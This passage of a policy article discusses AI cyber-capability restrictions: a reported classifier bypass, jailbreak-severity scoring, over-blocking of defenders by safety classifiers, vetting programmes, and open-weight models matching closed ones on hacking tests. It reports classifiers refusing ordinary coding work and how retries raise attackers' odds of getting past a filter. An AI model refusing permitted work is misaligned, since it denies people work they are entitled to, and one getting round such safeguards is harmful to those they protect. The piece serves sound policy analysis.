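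If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it had a major product offline. The government may also have been reacting to more than one finding, since Fox Business' sources said officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

### The return and wider access

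On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

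Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily someone could learn the method. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would presumably score low on the first two. Such a scale might have shortened the argument over severity, but it would not have settled who gets to decide. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

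Access began to widen in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced on 21 August that Mythos 5 was available inside the Claude Security code scanner, and that there would be a $35 million fund for open-source security. By November, large customers could use Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security without verification. The booking company, which had no way to use a Mythos model in April, could now scan its code with one if it bought an enterprise plan.

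Fable 5.2, released the same month, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, according to Pogorelec. Blocks on cybersecurity requests fell by about 60%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

### Blocking a defender or helping an attacker

A safeguard can err by blocking a defender or by failing to block an attacker. With a given classifier, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because many of them only unlock requests inside it.

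A better classifier can reduce both errors, but it can't distinguish between identical requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The booking company might send this to patch its server, and a thief who had stolen the code might send the same words. To tell them apart, the developer needs other information, such as who is asking or what else they have asked for.

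Suppose a model receives a million security requests a month, and 1 in 1,000 comes from an attacker. A classifier blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 5% of defenders'.

| | From attackers | From defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 49,950 |
| Answered | 50 | 949,050 |

This classifier correctly classifies 95% of requests from each group, but it blocks about 53 requests from defenders for every one from an attacker.

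The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of safety. A 60% cut would take the total here from 50,900 to 20,360, and those remaining blocks could include all 950 of the attackers' requests or none of them. The fall in Fable 5.2's blocks is good evidence that the model has become less frustrating to use, but only tests with simulated attackers can show whether its safeguards are as strong as before.

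Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. This is one reason to monitor accounts over time as well as single requests. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this policy hurts it with customers.

Whether to block a request that both defenders and attackers send depends on how much harm answering it would do. Suppose each blocked defender loses $20 worth of time. There are 999 defenders for each attacker, so stopping one attacker costs defenders about $20,000. That is worth it if the answer would help someone attack a hospital, but not if any public model would give the same answer. This is why the capabilities of weaker models were central to the June dispute.

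Vetting changes this calculation because it makes attackers rarer. Suppose a vetting programme keeps out 99% of attackers, but also 20% of defenders because they can't prove their credentials. Its members would then make 10 of the original attacker requests and 799,200 of the original defender requests. Blocking a shared request inside the programme would cost defenders about $1.6 million per attacker stopped, so the developer has a much stronger reason to answer it. But the other 199,800 defender requests, from people the programme excluded, would still face the stricter filter.

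Nobody has published the real share of attackers, and it probably differs greatly between kinds of request.

### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started its vetting programme, with $10 million in credits for defenders, on 5 February, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red, while Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels.

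| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Blue | Defense Access |
| For organisations only | Red | Red Team Access, up to 75 users; Specialized Access, up to 25 |
| Entry-level work | Checking reported flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware | Similar |
| Higher-level work | Authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development; critical infrastructure at the top level |
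| Looser safeguards on the newest top model | GPT-6.2 Astra, at Red only | Mythos 5.2, at every level |

An independent researcher can apply to use Anthropic's strongest security model with fewer blocks, but can't do the same with OpenAI's flagship. Anthropic still sets different limits on what users at each access level may do with the model.

OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and potential to strengthen security more widely. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but lacks a recognised accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, two testers with security certifications, and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews applications for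 the top level with the US government.

Vetting can't guarantee good behaviour after approval. An approved tester might attack a system without permission, or a thief might steal the tester's login. Anthropic therefore requires participants to use multi-factor login, and it normally keeps their data to check for misuse. It also bans some uses at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

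When the programme began, OpenAI said it would automatically monitor for suspicious activity. Its looser safeguards apply only if an administrator has enabled them and the user turns them on for that request. OpenAI requires separate approval for its specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and accepts API requests to it only from approved IP addresses. Both companies keep some safeguards in place and bar approved users from giving their own customers direct access.

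### The case for a head start, and the objections

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) considers the April restriction a reasonable trade-off because it gave trusted teams time to prepare. Willison quotes Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying that AI-written security reports had recently gone from obvious junk to real findings. If public models were already producing useful reports, a stronger one could plausibly have helped attackers quickly.

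But the head start was unequal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Access affects competition as well as safety, since a security company with the strongest model may be able to build products that its rivals can't. Access also depends on nationality. When the government partly relaxed its controls in June, it approved only US organisations, and Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait.

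A private company also makes most of these decisions. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an organisation's access at its sole discretion. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind, but it still runs its own verification programme. Government gatekeeping can go wrong too. The June controls were aimed at foreign nationals but cut off every user. A body with published criteria and a right of appeal would probably be fairer than either the company or the government, though it might be slower.

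Restriction can also be good marketing. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Willison agrees that calling a model too dangerous to release creates excitement, but considers the caution justified in this case. Epoch AI's analysis partly supports both views, because it found a real jump in exploiting flaws but an uncertain gain in finding them. A large improvement in exploitation alone would still be a good reason for caution.

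The backlog of unpatched flaws is a more serious objection, since a head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws during it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public records for VulnCheck in September. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Reports that look urgent may therefore take time away from more important work. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

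Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, of which the company had reported 13% to maintainers. Known patches rose by 532 between 22 May and 2 November, or about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining reported flaws, even if no new reports arrived. The actual time is probably shorter, because some reports are wrong and others describe flaws that don't need a patch. But giving more people access to a flaw-finding model would not reduce the backlog unless they also helped with repairs.

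### How long a head start lasts

AISI estimates closed models' head start by finding which older closed model a new open-weight model matches. In July it put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gets a similar figure from Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks. The latest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which tests a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

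| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, single security tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, practice networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, index of benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new practice networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published November 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

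The new networks have stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

Models that perform equally well on practice networks may differ in other security skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that the previous Kimi model completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. But it didn't take full control using any of the 41 browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest models did so with about 20. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be behind at writing exploits, even though it has caught up with Mythos 5 at moving through a network.

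The best closed models have also improved. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed AISI's hardest network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete. Restricting the newest models therefore still keeps some skills from attackers, but each skill probably stays restricted for only about half a year.

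For skills at roughly the Mythos level, the head start lasted about seven months, from April to November. Companies such as Mozilla could use that time well, but many volunteer maintainers still had a long backlog when it ended.

Some observers think restriction has already failed. Lawfare describes a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as a sign that its members no longer believe they can keep these skills from malicious users. The article also argues this, because open-weight models are already very useful for attacks. That is a good reason to prepare for attacks now, but delaying attackers' access still helps, since a vendor can fix many flaws in six months.

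Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, but a hospital can't.

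The disagreement is partly about which defenders matter most. A technology company with its own security team can start using an open model immediately, while a hospital may have to wait for its suppliers. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the risks of open models in October after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, but noted that people were also putting far more resources into patching.

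Governments have much less control over open-weight models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the security risks of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones. Even if it did, the review would have to happen before the weights were published, and Moonshot AI is outside US jurisdiction.
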